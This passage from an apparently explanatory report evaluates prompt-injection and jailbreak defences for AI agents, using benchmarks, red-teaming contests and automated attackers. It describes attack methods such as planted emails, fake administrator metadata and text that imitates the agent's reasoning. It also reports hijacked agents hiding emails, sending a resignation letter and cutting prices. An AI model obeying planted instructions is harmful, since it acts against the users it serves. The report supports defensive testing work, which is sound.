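Across the seven defences, the average rose by 20.1 percentage points on one model and 11.5 on a second, a mean rise of 15.8 points. The rise was smallest for prompt sandwiching, at 2 points, and largest for PIGuard, which had one of the best benchmark scores.

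These figures probably overstate the effect of adaptation. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40, which the team chose because the undefended model had failed on them. The rate for the undefended model rose by 11 points in the same comparison, even though there was no defence to get around. PIGuard's rise of 44 points is much larger, so adaptation probably explains most of it.

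### When the model deserves the credit

A defence can also get a good score because the model underneath it is hard to attack. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and found that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Any defence added to that model, even one that did nothing, would appear to stop nearly every attack. A seller could truthfully advertise that result, so a buyer should ask how often the attack succeeds on the same model without the defence.

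A low attack success rate on an undefended model can also mislead. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the fixed attack never worked on undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the search program succeeded in 75% of cases. Haiku may really be more resistant, since AutoDojo's adaptive attack succeeded against it in only 1.8% of cases, although that attack had a far smaller budget.

AutoDojo is a version of AgentDojo that writes new attacks for each agent and defence it tests. A language model takes earlier attempts and their success rates, generates a possible explanation for the results, and writes a new attempt. It does this six times for each of the attacker's goals. It has information about the general kinds of defence, but not about which one the agent uses. On GPT-4o-mini, it raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%. With twelve rounds instead of six, the rate reached 31%.

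The attacking model's success rate fell from 28% to 23% when it was also given PIGuard's scores and the reason each attempt failed. The model adapted its text to get past the filter, and the text became less effective at directing the agent. This is a case of what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, and it shows that automated attackers can fail to benefit from information that a skilled person would use.

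AutoDojo's results also depend on how fully the user specifies the task. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17% of cases where the user specified the whole task, and in 54% where the user let the content the agent read determine the action. There were only 24 cases of the second kind, but the pattern held for most of the filters and prompting defences. In one example, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had changed the account number, and the filter found no instruction to remove. An employee who tells the shop's assistant to "deal with this complaint" creates a similar risk, because the customer's email largely determines what the assistant does.

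### What do the benchmarks leave out?

Even tests that use adaptive attacks cover only the attacker goals that somebody thought to include. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) checked how many of the possible attacks public benchmarks cover in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. They used a language model to collect attacks from 932 papers, and sorted 507 types of attack into a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's goals: getting around safety training, hijacking tools, stealing information and disrupting the service. Its six columns are techniques, such as persuasion, disguised text and planted instructions.

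The team then read the documentation of three leading benchmarks to see which of the 24 cells they test. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, covers four cells, all concerning safety training, two of them only partially. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, planted instructions for hijacking tools and for stealing information. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most six cells, or 25%. Three more benchmarks covered no additional cells.

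None of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service, although one published attack made a model produce 46 times as many tokens as normal. The shop pays per request, so an email that kept the assistant looking up orders could run up its bill. The benchmarks also leave out attacks that deceive an agent into misusing its ordinary tools, such as a customer lying about a missing parcel to get a refund.

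The covered cells make up 25% of the grid but contain about 80% of the attack types in the collection, though this partly reflects what researchers like to study. The grid gives every cell equal weight, and five cells contain no known type of attack, so the 25% is not the share of real attacks that get tested. The audit included only six benchmarks, and companies may have private tests that cover more. An owner can still use the grid to look for gaps by marking which cells apply to the product and which of those a test has covered.

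### Which defences held up better, and what did they cost?

The defences that did best in AutoDojo are elaborate permission gates. They restrict what the agent can do, so they do not need to recognise an attack. Progent uses a model to turn the user's request into rules about which tool calls to allow, and ordinary code enforces the rules. ROPE traces where sensitive values came from, such as the account that will receive a payment, and blocks the action if a value came from untrusted text. CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, while a second model reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. CaMeL also checks where the values in each tool call came from.

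The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini. The second column shows how often the agent completed ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it. The last two columns give attack success rates per case.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
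| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack because its rules forbid reusing an existing attack. A real attacker would use whichever worked better.

CaMeL stopped every attack on this model, but with it the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. Progent and ROPE seem to balance security and task completion better here. Ma and colleagues also tested them on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, where the agent completed 47% of tasks undefended, 43% with ROPE and only 7% with Progent. Ma and several of these colleagues also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

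Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Planted text cannot change such a plan, so most of their attacks would certainly have failed. They note that these defences suit only some tasks. They are difficult to apply to the shop's assistant, because the order number for a refund usually arrives in the customer's email. Strictly banning values from untrusted text would block honest customers' refunds along with fraudulent ones. The shop could make an exception when the email comes from the address on the order, but a customer who lies about their own order would still pass this check.

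Better training may also help. He et al. trained a model to explain, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request. They also rewarded their attacking program for variety so that it wouldn't repeat the same few templates. On Qwen3-4B, six adaptive attacks then succeeded in an average of 2.9% of cases, down from 32.1% with no defence, and the most effective succeeded in three of 40. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 62% to 61%. In some of the remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. The defence's own developers ran these tests, and given the history of image defences, the results need independent testing.

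A defence can also adapt. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a judge to examine each completed task, turns every harmful result into a written rule, and adds the relevant rules to later prompts. In jailbreak tests on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests from 26% to 3%, but an adaptive attack called AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded in 98% of cases. With the evolving rules, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded in 18%. The agent completed as many ordinary AgentDojo tasks as before, and slightly fewer on another benchmark. The defence gains rules only from attacks that the judge detects, and in these tests the judge was the same model as the agent, so an attack that deceived both would add no rule.

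### What are benchmarks still good for?

A fixed benchmark is an easy way to rule out weak defences. On GPT-4o-mini, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack only from 59% to 52%, so an application owner who wants strong protection could reject it without running an adaptive test.

Benchmarks are also useful for regression checks, which show whether a change has broken something that used to work. The shop could save every attack its red team tries and rerun them all whenever the AI developer updates the model. If the assistant used to resist all the saved emails and now obeys five, the shop knows something has gone wrong. The check loses its value if anyone trains the model or tunes the filter on those same emails, because the score can then improve without the assistant becoming safer.

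Adaptive attacks can reverse the ranking of two products, so an owner who compares them using only fixed attacks may choose the worse one. In the tests on Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks succeeded in an average of 3% of cases against PIGuard and 17% against prompt sandwiching, while adaptive attacks averaged 34% and 16%. Fixed attacks are safer for comparing two versions of the same product, or for seeing which known attacks each product misses.

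A fixed set of tasks works better for measuring usefulness than for measuring security, because honest users do not rewrite their requests to defeat the defence. But the tasks need to resemble the owner's own. Progent barely reduced the agent's usefulness on AgentDojo but made it nearly useless on AgentDyn. The shop should therefore try any new defence on a few hundred of its own old emails before relying on either result.

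## Who finds more weaknesses, people or automated attackers?

An application's owner can find an adaptive attacker by running a public contest, hiring experts or using another language model. In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 contest, people did better than the search program. By mid-2026, the best automated attackers were finding more working attacks than people did in scenarios prepared in advance. People are probably still better at thinking of attacks for which nobody has prepared a scenario, but there is less evidence for this.

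### What have large contests found?

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, runs some of the largest contests. It ran its Agent Red Teaming challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) reported that entrants competing for $171,800 in prizes made 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to do one of 44 harmful things. About 62,000 of them, or 3.4%, worked. In a talk about the results, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou adds that between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

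Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, held in late 2025, was smaller but had a stricter definition of success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task, and the contestant wrote part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the planted text has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

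A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final message hid the attack from the user. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the harmful action, but only about half of those stayed hidden.

Contestants successfully attacked every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These counts exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

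Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, even for the most robust models, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. But these attacks didn't necessarily exploit new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. A contestant could change a few words of a working attack and count it again on another scenario. One person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation, and these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

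Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Part of this asymmetry may come from how people worked, since a contestant could develop an idea on an easy model and then refine it for a hard one. But the asymmetry suggests that a red team with little time should keep the attacks that work on the most robust model it can break and try them on the others, as an attacker could.

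The contestants saw the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, down to details such as the ID of an email. Most real attackers would have to discover or guess these things. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off their filters, but contestants could not build up an attack over several exchanges.

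*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the next big contest, IPI Black, which offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios every week until 2 November. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

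Researchers can also keep a crowd's attacks and reuse them. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) introduced the b3 benchmark, which consists of crowdsourced attacks on defences for particular tasks. The benchmark makes it easy to compare many models on attacks that people wrote, but these attacks are static, so they don't adapt to the model being tested.

### Two thousand people against one email assistant

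A 2026 challenge was closer to the invented shop's situation. In February, the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address, posted the address on the forum Hacker News and invited people to make the agent reveal a secret file. The agent was OpenClaw running on Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of security instructions. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. The challenge cost $500 in AI fees, and Google suspended the agent's email account because it received so many messages.

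Attacks on Opus 4.5 in the Arena succeeded 0.5% of the time, and at that rate 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 successes. Opus 4.6 is a newer model, but the attackers also faced much harder conditions. The rules, which Irarrázaval posted under the name cucho (2026), banned automated mass sending, and the agent was not normally supposed to reply. When an attempt failed, most participants therefore learned only that it had failed.

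The agent was also unusually alert. Irarrázaval's *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), written after the first 4,000 emails, reports that the agent began skipping messages because it assumed they were attacks. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. The shop's assistant, by contrast, would see perhaps one attack among hundreds of genuine complaints that it has to answer.

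Most of the attempts were single emails, although one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous. The challenge is therefore good evidence that a well-instructed leading model can resist a crowd of casual attackers, but it hardly tested patient ones. Willison found the result encouraging, but would still not deploy an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

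### How do contestants differ from criminals?

The table compares the two groups of participants with the customer who wants an undeserved refund from the shop.

| | Arena contestants | Email-challenge participants | The shop's dishonest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward** | A share of $40,000 | A bounty from a sponsor | A $45 refund |
| **Knowledge** | The conversation and the exact action to trigger | The model and the file to steal | That software answers the emails |
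| **Feedback** | The agent's response to every attempt | Usually none | A reply, if one arrives |
| **Cost of failure** | Lost time | Lost time, or a ban for mass sending | A closed account and a real name on record |

Contest prizes affect which weaknesses people look for. In an earlier contest to attack an email assistant, contestants earned extra points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few others had, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025). Such rules push people towards hard and unusual problems, whereas a thief would rather repeat the easiest attack that pays. A contest can therefore uncover many kinds of weakness and still be a poor guide to which ones criminals will use.

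Contest prizes are also small compared with the proceeds of some thefts. The Arena's prize fund came to $86 per participant, whereas the first Bankr theft took tokens worth well over $100,000. Someone who had found a reliable way to steal that much might not enter it in a contest.

Contestants usually get better feedback than criminals. In one contest, Gray Swan showed participants the system prompts, the models' reasoning and the judges' criteria and scores. This information helps contestants find more weaknesses in a few weeks, which is the purpose of a contest, but it also makes their success rate a poor guide to how often an outsider without it would succeed.

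Attackers vary widely in skill and effort. In the Arena, a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, and everyone could switch to another model or scenario when they got stuck. A violent former partner looking for one customer's address has no other target, and might keep trying for months. He may also be a much less skilled hacker than the median contestant.

### OpenAI's attacker for its browser

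An AI developer can also give its own attacker advantages that no outsider has. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click, type and read web pages for the user. OpenAI trained a language model with reinforcement learning to attack the agent.

The attacker works in a loop:

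1. It writes a planted instruction, such as an email for the user's inbox.
2. It sends the instruction to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if the agent had come across that text.
3. The simulator returns everything the agent did, along with the agent's private reasoning.
4. The attacker revises the text and tries again, several times if necessary, before it submits a final version.

OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's full reasoning, which users cannot see, so it can tell why an attempt failed where an outsider would have to guess. In one example, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead.

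OpenAI retrains the agent on the discovered attacks that still work, and uses them to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around it. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can also give that technique to the automated attacker. By December 2025, one round of this process had produced a new model for all Atlas users.

OpenAI reported that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and that it used strategies absent from the company's human red teaming and from outside reports. OpenAI did not report success rates before or after the retraining, the number of attacks, or a comparison with people given the same time. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the new model resists a whole class of attack or mainly the examples it saw in training, which is a concern given the previous section's results on overfitting.

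### How much do repeated attempts help an automated attacker?

Two later studies measured automated attackers in more detail. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML conference, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack each other and themselves in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw the defender's answer after each one. The defender started every round with no memory of the earlier ones.

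Scored on the first round alone, the attackers almost always failed. The table gives the share of battles that they won against each defender.

| Defender | After one round | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer test would have found more. Learning from earlier rounds also helped. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its past attempts and the answers they received won 13 of 36 battles, while one with the same number of attempts but no memory of them won none.

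The contrast between the two columns comes partly from the study's design. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios so that successes could emerge over several rounds, which would tend to remove scenarios where the first attempt worked. The defenders' lack of memory also helped the attackers. In another set of battles, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could remember earlier rounds. An attacker has the same advantage if the shop's assistant starts a new conversation for every email.

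In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) studied jailbreaks instead of planted instructions. Franco used an uncensored open-weight model to attack Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, judged the answer harmful. The first three rows of the table give success rates per request, and the last gives the rate per disguised request.

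| Attack | How it works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Tries a branching tree of rewrites and drops the weak ones | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | Rewrites a request in response to each refusal | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| PAP | Uses one persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| h4rm3l | Applies fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not run |

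The PAIR results cover only some of the requests. The static disguises are clearly obsolete against the two models they were tested on. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording did nearly as well as the full search, so an attacker doesn't always need feedback. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference between the two Fable models.

Fable 5 did well against TAP in large part because it often returned no answer. It answered only 56% of the attempts in the TAP and PAP tests, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that each model answered, 9.7% succeeded against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. An owner may be happy with a model that doesn't answer attacks, as long as it still answers honest users.

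In Franco's tests, about half of TAP's successes against Fable 5 came in the first of three rounds, whereas Jain and colleagues saw almost no early successes. TAP tries several rewordings in each round, and the two studies measured different kinds of attack, so there is probably no general answer to how many rounds are enough. A tester can plot successes against rounds and continue while the curve is still rising. Franco tested the models without the filters and monitoring of a finished product, so the success rates probably overstate how often the same attacks would work against one.

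### Have automated attackers overtaken people?

OpenAI trained its next automated attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, while a varied group of defending models earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it had used for the same stage of training its recent main models.

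The company then ran GPT-Red on a copy of the Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

The comparison favours GPT-Red in some ways. It could test drafts on the target before settling on an attack, and during training it often saw the probabilities that the target assigned to each token, which contestants did not. Feedback seems to account for much of the gap, because ordinary GPT-5.5 matched people when it couldn't test its attacks and did far better when it could. It is also unclear what the figures measure, since OpenAI's announcement counts scenarios while the paper describes an average attack success rate. Still, a gap between 13% and 84% is too large to dismiss, and it undermines the idea that the Arena's results were an upper bound rather than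 a measure of what those contestants managed.

A second team reached a similar result with a different attacker, PIMiner, presented in *Agent Against Agent* (2026). Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Arena's scenarios, PIMiner succeeded in 28.6% of cases with one attempt and 42.9% with ten. The Arena's contestants averaged 1.0% per attempt on that model, but their average includes beginners and people trying out half-formed ideas, so the 29-fold difference doesn't measure PIMiner's advantage over a skilled person. PIMiner did much worse against Opus 4.5, which had also been the hardest model for people.

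GPT-Red also worked outside a simulation. An agent built by the company Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and taking orders over Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item costing over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The successful message contained fake metadata that made it appear to come from an administrator. The attack was very different from what most criminals could do, because few would have such a good copy to practise on, but an owner could easily build one for a test.

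People and programs sometimes arrive at the same idea. OpenAI highlights an attack in which GPT-Red wrote planted text that imitated the target's reasoning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that Ye and colleagues discovered the same technique independently. It was also the most successful of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified among the Arena's contestants. GPT-Red's advantage may come less from originality than from working out how to apply an idea to each target. The distinction between human and automated attacks is also becoming less clear. One contestant told Gray Swan that Claude had written the 4,225-word fake system prompt used in a successful jailbreak.

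OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and how well the model resists attacks depends heavily on the attacker. The Arena's saved human attacks all failed against GPT-5.6, but new attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the same scenarios still succeeded in some attempts, though less than 4%. OpenAI also reports in its announcement that GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on sets of strong attacks and whole areas of work that OpenAI had kept out of the training. The 0.05% figure is for an attacker that the model had trained against, so the harder sets are a better guide to what a new attacker might achieve.

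### Many successes, few weaknesses

Automated attackers can produce thousands of successes that all exploit the same flaw. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* noted early on that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that did not work. The problem recurred during the work on GPT-Red, when attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attack. Training against many defenders at once made the attacks more varied.

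*AutoPI* (2026) treats the number of distinct weaknesses found as a goal in its own right. In one comparison, an attacker with a respectable success rate found 24 unique vulnerabilities, fewer than a third as many as the other. Repetition among attacks also matters for defence. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on a larger set of attacks left agents easier to hijack.

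A mixed team of attacking models may well find more kinds of weakness than a single model, but the counts reported by Jain and colleagues don't establish this. Three models together produced 25 different successful texts against Opus 4.6, while the best of the three produced 15. However, the three models together had three times as many battles, and at its own rate the best attacker would have produced about 45 texts in that many. Texts also counted as different unless they matched exactly, so two slightly different wordings of the same attack would count as two.

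Sorting attacks by how they persuade the model is more informative, because testing many variations of one trick reveals little about the other kinds. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyses 1,433 winning attacks from a related competition, in which 22 teams built attacking and defending agents. Four kinds of persuasion accounted for 46% of the attacks and worked across 14 of the 21 scenarios. One was to invent a prior approval, which fooled both an agent that checks expenses and one that reorders industrial supplies.

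The competition also showed a danger of practising on known scenarios. One team's attacker recognised each scenario and chose an attack specialised for it. That team dropped at least 13 places when the organisers switched to unseen scenarios. Another team, which had built a general set of techniques, climbed at least as many.

### What can people still do better?

Wallace and colleagues caution that their result does not show that GPT-Red is generally better than people, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it never tried. Every comparison above used scenarios that people had written, which fixed the attacker's goal and the place for the planted text. Choosing both is a large part of a real attacker's work.

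When CAISI tested an OpenAI agent, for example, its experts found ordinary software flaws but at first thought the product's other protections would stop an attacker from using them. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the whole chain worked about half the time, according to OpenAI. A program that could only rewrite one email would never have found this chain. That limit comes from how testers set up today's attacking programs, and it may not last, since AI systems are getting much better at finding software flaws.

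Automated attackers can also refuse to attack. Jain and colleagues point out that their attacking models sometimes decline, so people can pursue strategies that the models will not. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) quotes Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a developer of such tools, who has seen the same refusals in legitimate tests. Franco avoided them by using an uncensored model. A tester who sees no successful attacks in a category should check whether the attacker tried any.

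### Dividing the work

Expert attackers are expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), which studies a defence that turns untrusted text into an image, seven specialists spent 144 hours attacking at a cost of about $20,000, or nearly $140 an hour. Of the 2,894 attack strategies they submitted, 386 worked against at least one model. The study also ran automated attackers and combined their successful attacks with the human ones. This is sensible because the owner needs to know what the weaknesses are, and it matters little who found them.

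Running an attacking program for another hour costs much less than paying a person to do the same. Help Net Security describes a case in which one operator stated the goals in plain language, and an agent from the security company Dreadnode ran 674 attacks in about three hours. Few people could have written that many attacks in a week. The 85% success rate is unremarkable, because the target was Llama Scout, a mid-sized open model from 2025.

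For the invented shop, people should start by choosing the goals and tracing the routes, since a program set up to attack through emails will never try the address field. The shop can then run the program against a copy of the assistant with fictitious customers. It could give the program the system prompt and the guardrail's verdicts, have it pursue each goal through each route, and reward it for attacks that differ from those it has already found. Most small shops cannot train anything like GPT-Red, but free tools can run a ready-made model as an attacker.

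People would then read the program's successful attacks, group them by the trick involved, and discard any that the judge had scored wrongly. They would also pick out the ones that a real stranger, with 20 emails and little feedback, might plausibly have reached. Near misses are worth reading too. In Lambda's analysis, about 9% of the successful attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, often because of a single word.

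Experts' time is the most expensive, so the shop should save it for attacks the program could not carry out. An expert might phone an employee to learn how the shop words its internal messages and then imitate the style in an email, or keep up a friendly correspondence for a week before asking for anything. If one of these attacks works, the program can produce hundreds of variations, so the shop can check whether its fix stops the trick itself or only the expert's wording.

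## What do attack success rates say about real risk?

An attack success rate depends at least as much on the test as on the model, though buyers tend to read it as a fact about the model. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model, are detailed enough to show this. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers indirect prompt injection in coding, operating a computer through its screen, and web browsing. The table gives the results with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts.

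| Work | Attempts per scenario | Added guardrails | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | 200 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | 200 | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browsing | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

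Probes check the output of the agent's tools for planted instructions. Auto mode combines them with a second guardrail that blocks dangerous tool calls. On a separate benchmark of 28 scenarios, with no added guardrails, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. Depending on which result they chose, someone could truthfully report a 0% success rate or say that attackers broke a third of the coding scenarios.

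### What happens after ten or a hundred attempts?

Attacks on Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded more often when attackers had more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The attacks came from a Gray Swan benchmark and were unusually strong, because Gray Swan had selected ones that worked on several models.

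If every attempt had the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported 63% is far lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. If *p*ᵢ is the chance per attempt in scenario *i*, the average across *n* scenarios is

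*S*(*k*) = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ].

When the *p*ᵢ differ, *S*(*k*) is always lower than the simple formula predicts for more than one attempt, because extra attempts add nothing in easy scenarios where an attack has already succeeded, and little in very hard ones. The table compares the reported figures with two invented mixtures of scenarios.

| Attempts | All scenarios equally hard | 63% fall at 7.5% per attempt, 37% never fall | 60% fall at 7.75% per attempt, 40% at 0.075% | Reported |
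|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | About 100% | 63% | 81% | None |

Both mixtures fit the reported figures almost perfectly, but they predict different success rates after a thousand attempts. The reported rates are therefore not enough to tell whether attacks in the hard scenarios are impossible or just take more attempts. Later attempts may also have resembled earlier ones, which would flatten the curve in the same way.

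The difference matters to an owner with only one scenario to worry about. In the first mixture, a stranger who sends the shop 20 emails succeeds 79% of the time if the shop's scenario is weak and never if it is strong, so the average of 50% is wrong in either case.

Opus 5's computer-use results are a real example. Attackers succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Their success rate in that scenario was 7.5%. The browsing results are similarly uneven. Attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and 3.7% of attempts succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally hard, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 40 of them, but they did so in 11.

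### Did the model change, or the test?

Successive system cards are not necessarily a record of progress. The table shows the share of scenarios that attackers broke at least once, as reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, from February, and in its later card for Opus 4.8.

| Work | Attempts | Opus 4.6, no guardrails | Opus 4.6, guardrails | Opus 4.8, no guardrails | Opus 4.8, guardrails |
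|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0% | 0% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Computer use | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 62.8% | 3.9% |

All the figures are for extended thinking, except the 0.8%, which Anthropic measured without it.

Opus 4.8 looks much worse at resisting attacks during coding and browsing, but it faced stronger attackers. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had stopped finding successful coding attacks against the latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version against earlier models, including Opus 4.6. For browsing, Anthropic replaced an automated attacker with attacks that professional red teamers had developed in more complex environments. On the old browsing test, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was close to zero.

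Comparing different kinds of work within one system card can be just as misleading. Attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate in coding and 78.6% in computer use, but Gray Swan had supplied a stronger attacker for the computer-use test. The original attacker also had a 0% success rate in computer use against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. VentureBeat contrasted the 0% and 78.6% figures and described this as moving the same attack to a different setting. Some settings may well be more dangerous than others, but these two figures are poor evidence of that.

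In the computer-use tests, guardrails reduced the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 from 7.1% to 5.1%. The computer-use row seems to show that they made the model easier to attack because the share of broken scenarios rose by seven percentage points. There were only 14 scenarios, and the rise came from one of them going from no successes in 200 attempts to a single success.

Guardrails also differ from one version to the next. For its browser agent running on Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured attack success rates of 8.0% with no guardrails, 7.6% with its original ones and 1.4% with improved ones. A rate reported only as "with safeguards" could be either of the last two.

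Comparisons between companies need the same care. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts on the benchmark where Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time. The companies' public services may have included extra guardrails, while Opus 5 had none, so guardrails cannot explain its lead. The choice of attacks could distort other comparisons. Attackers in Gray Swan's contests tailor their attacks to the models in the contest, and those models tend to do worse on a benchmark built from it. By September, Anthropic had stopped reporting results for models that had been targets in the contests.

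### What do zero successes prove?

If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For the 129 browsing scenarios, the bound is about 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower it to 0.23%, but the ten attempts on each scenario are not independent. About 6,000 attempts failed in the email-assistant challenge, which would give a bound of 0.05%. That is also too low, because many of the emails came from the same people and the agent had started treating emails as suspicious.

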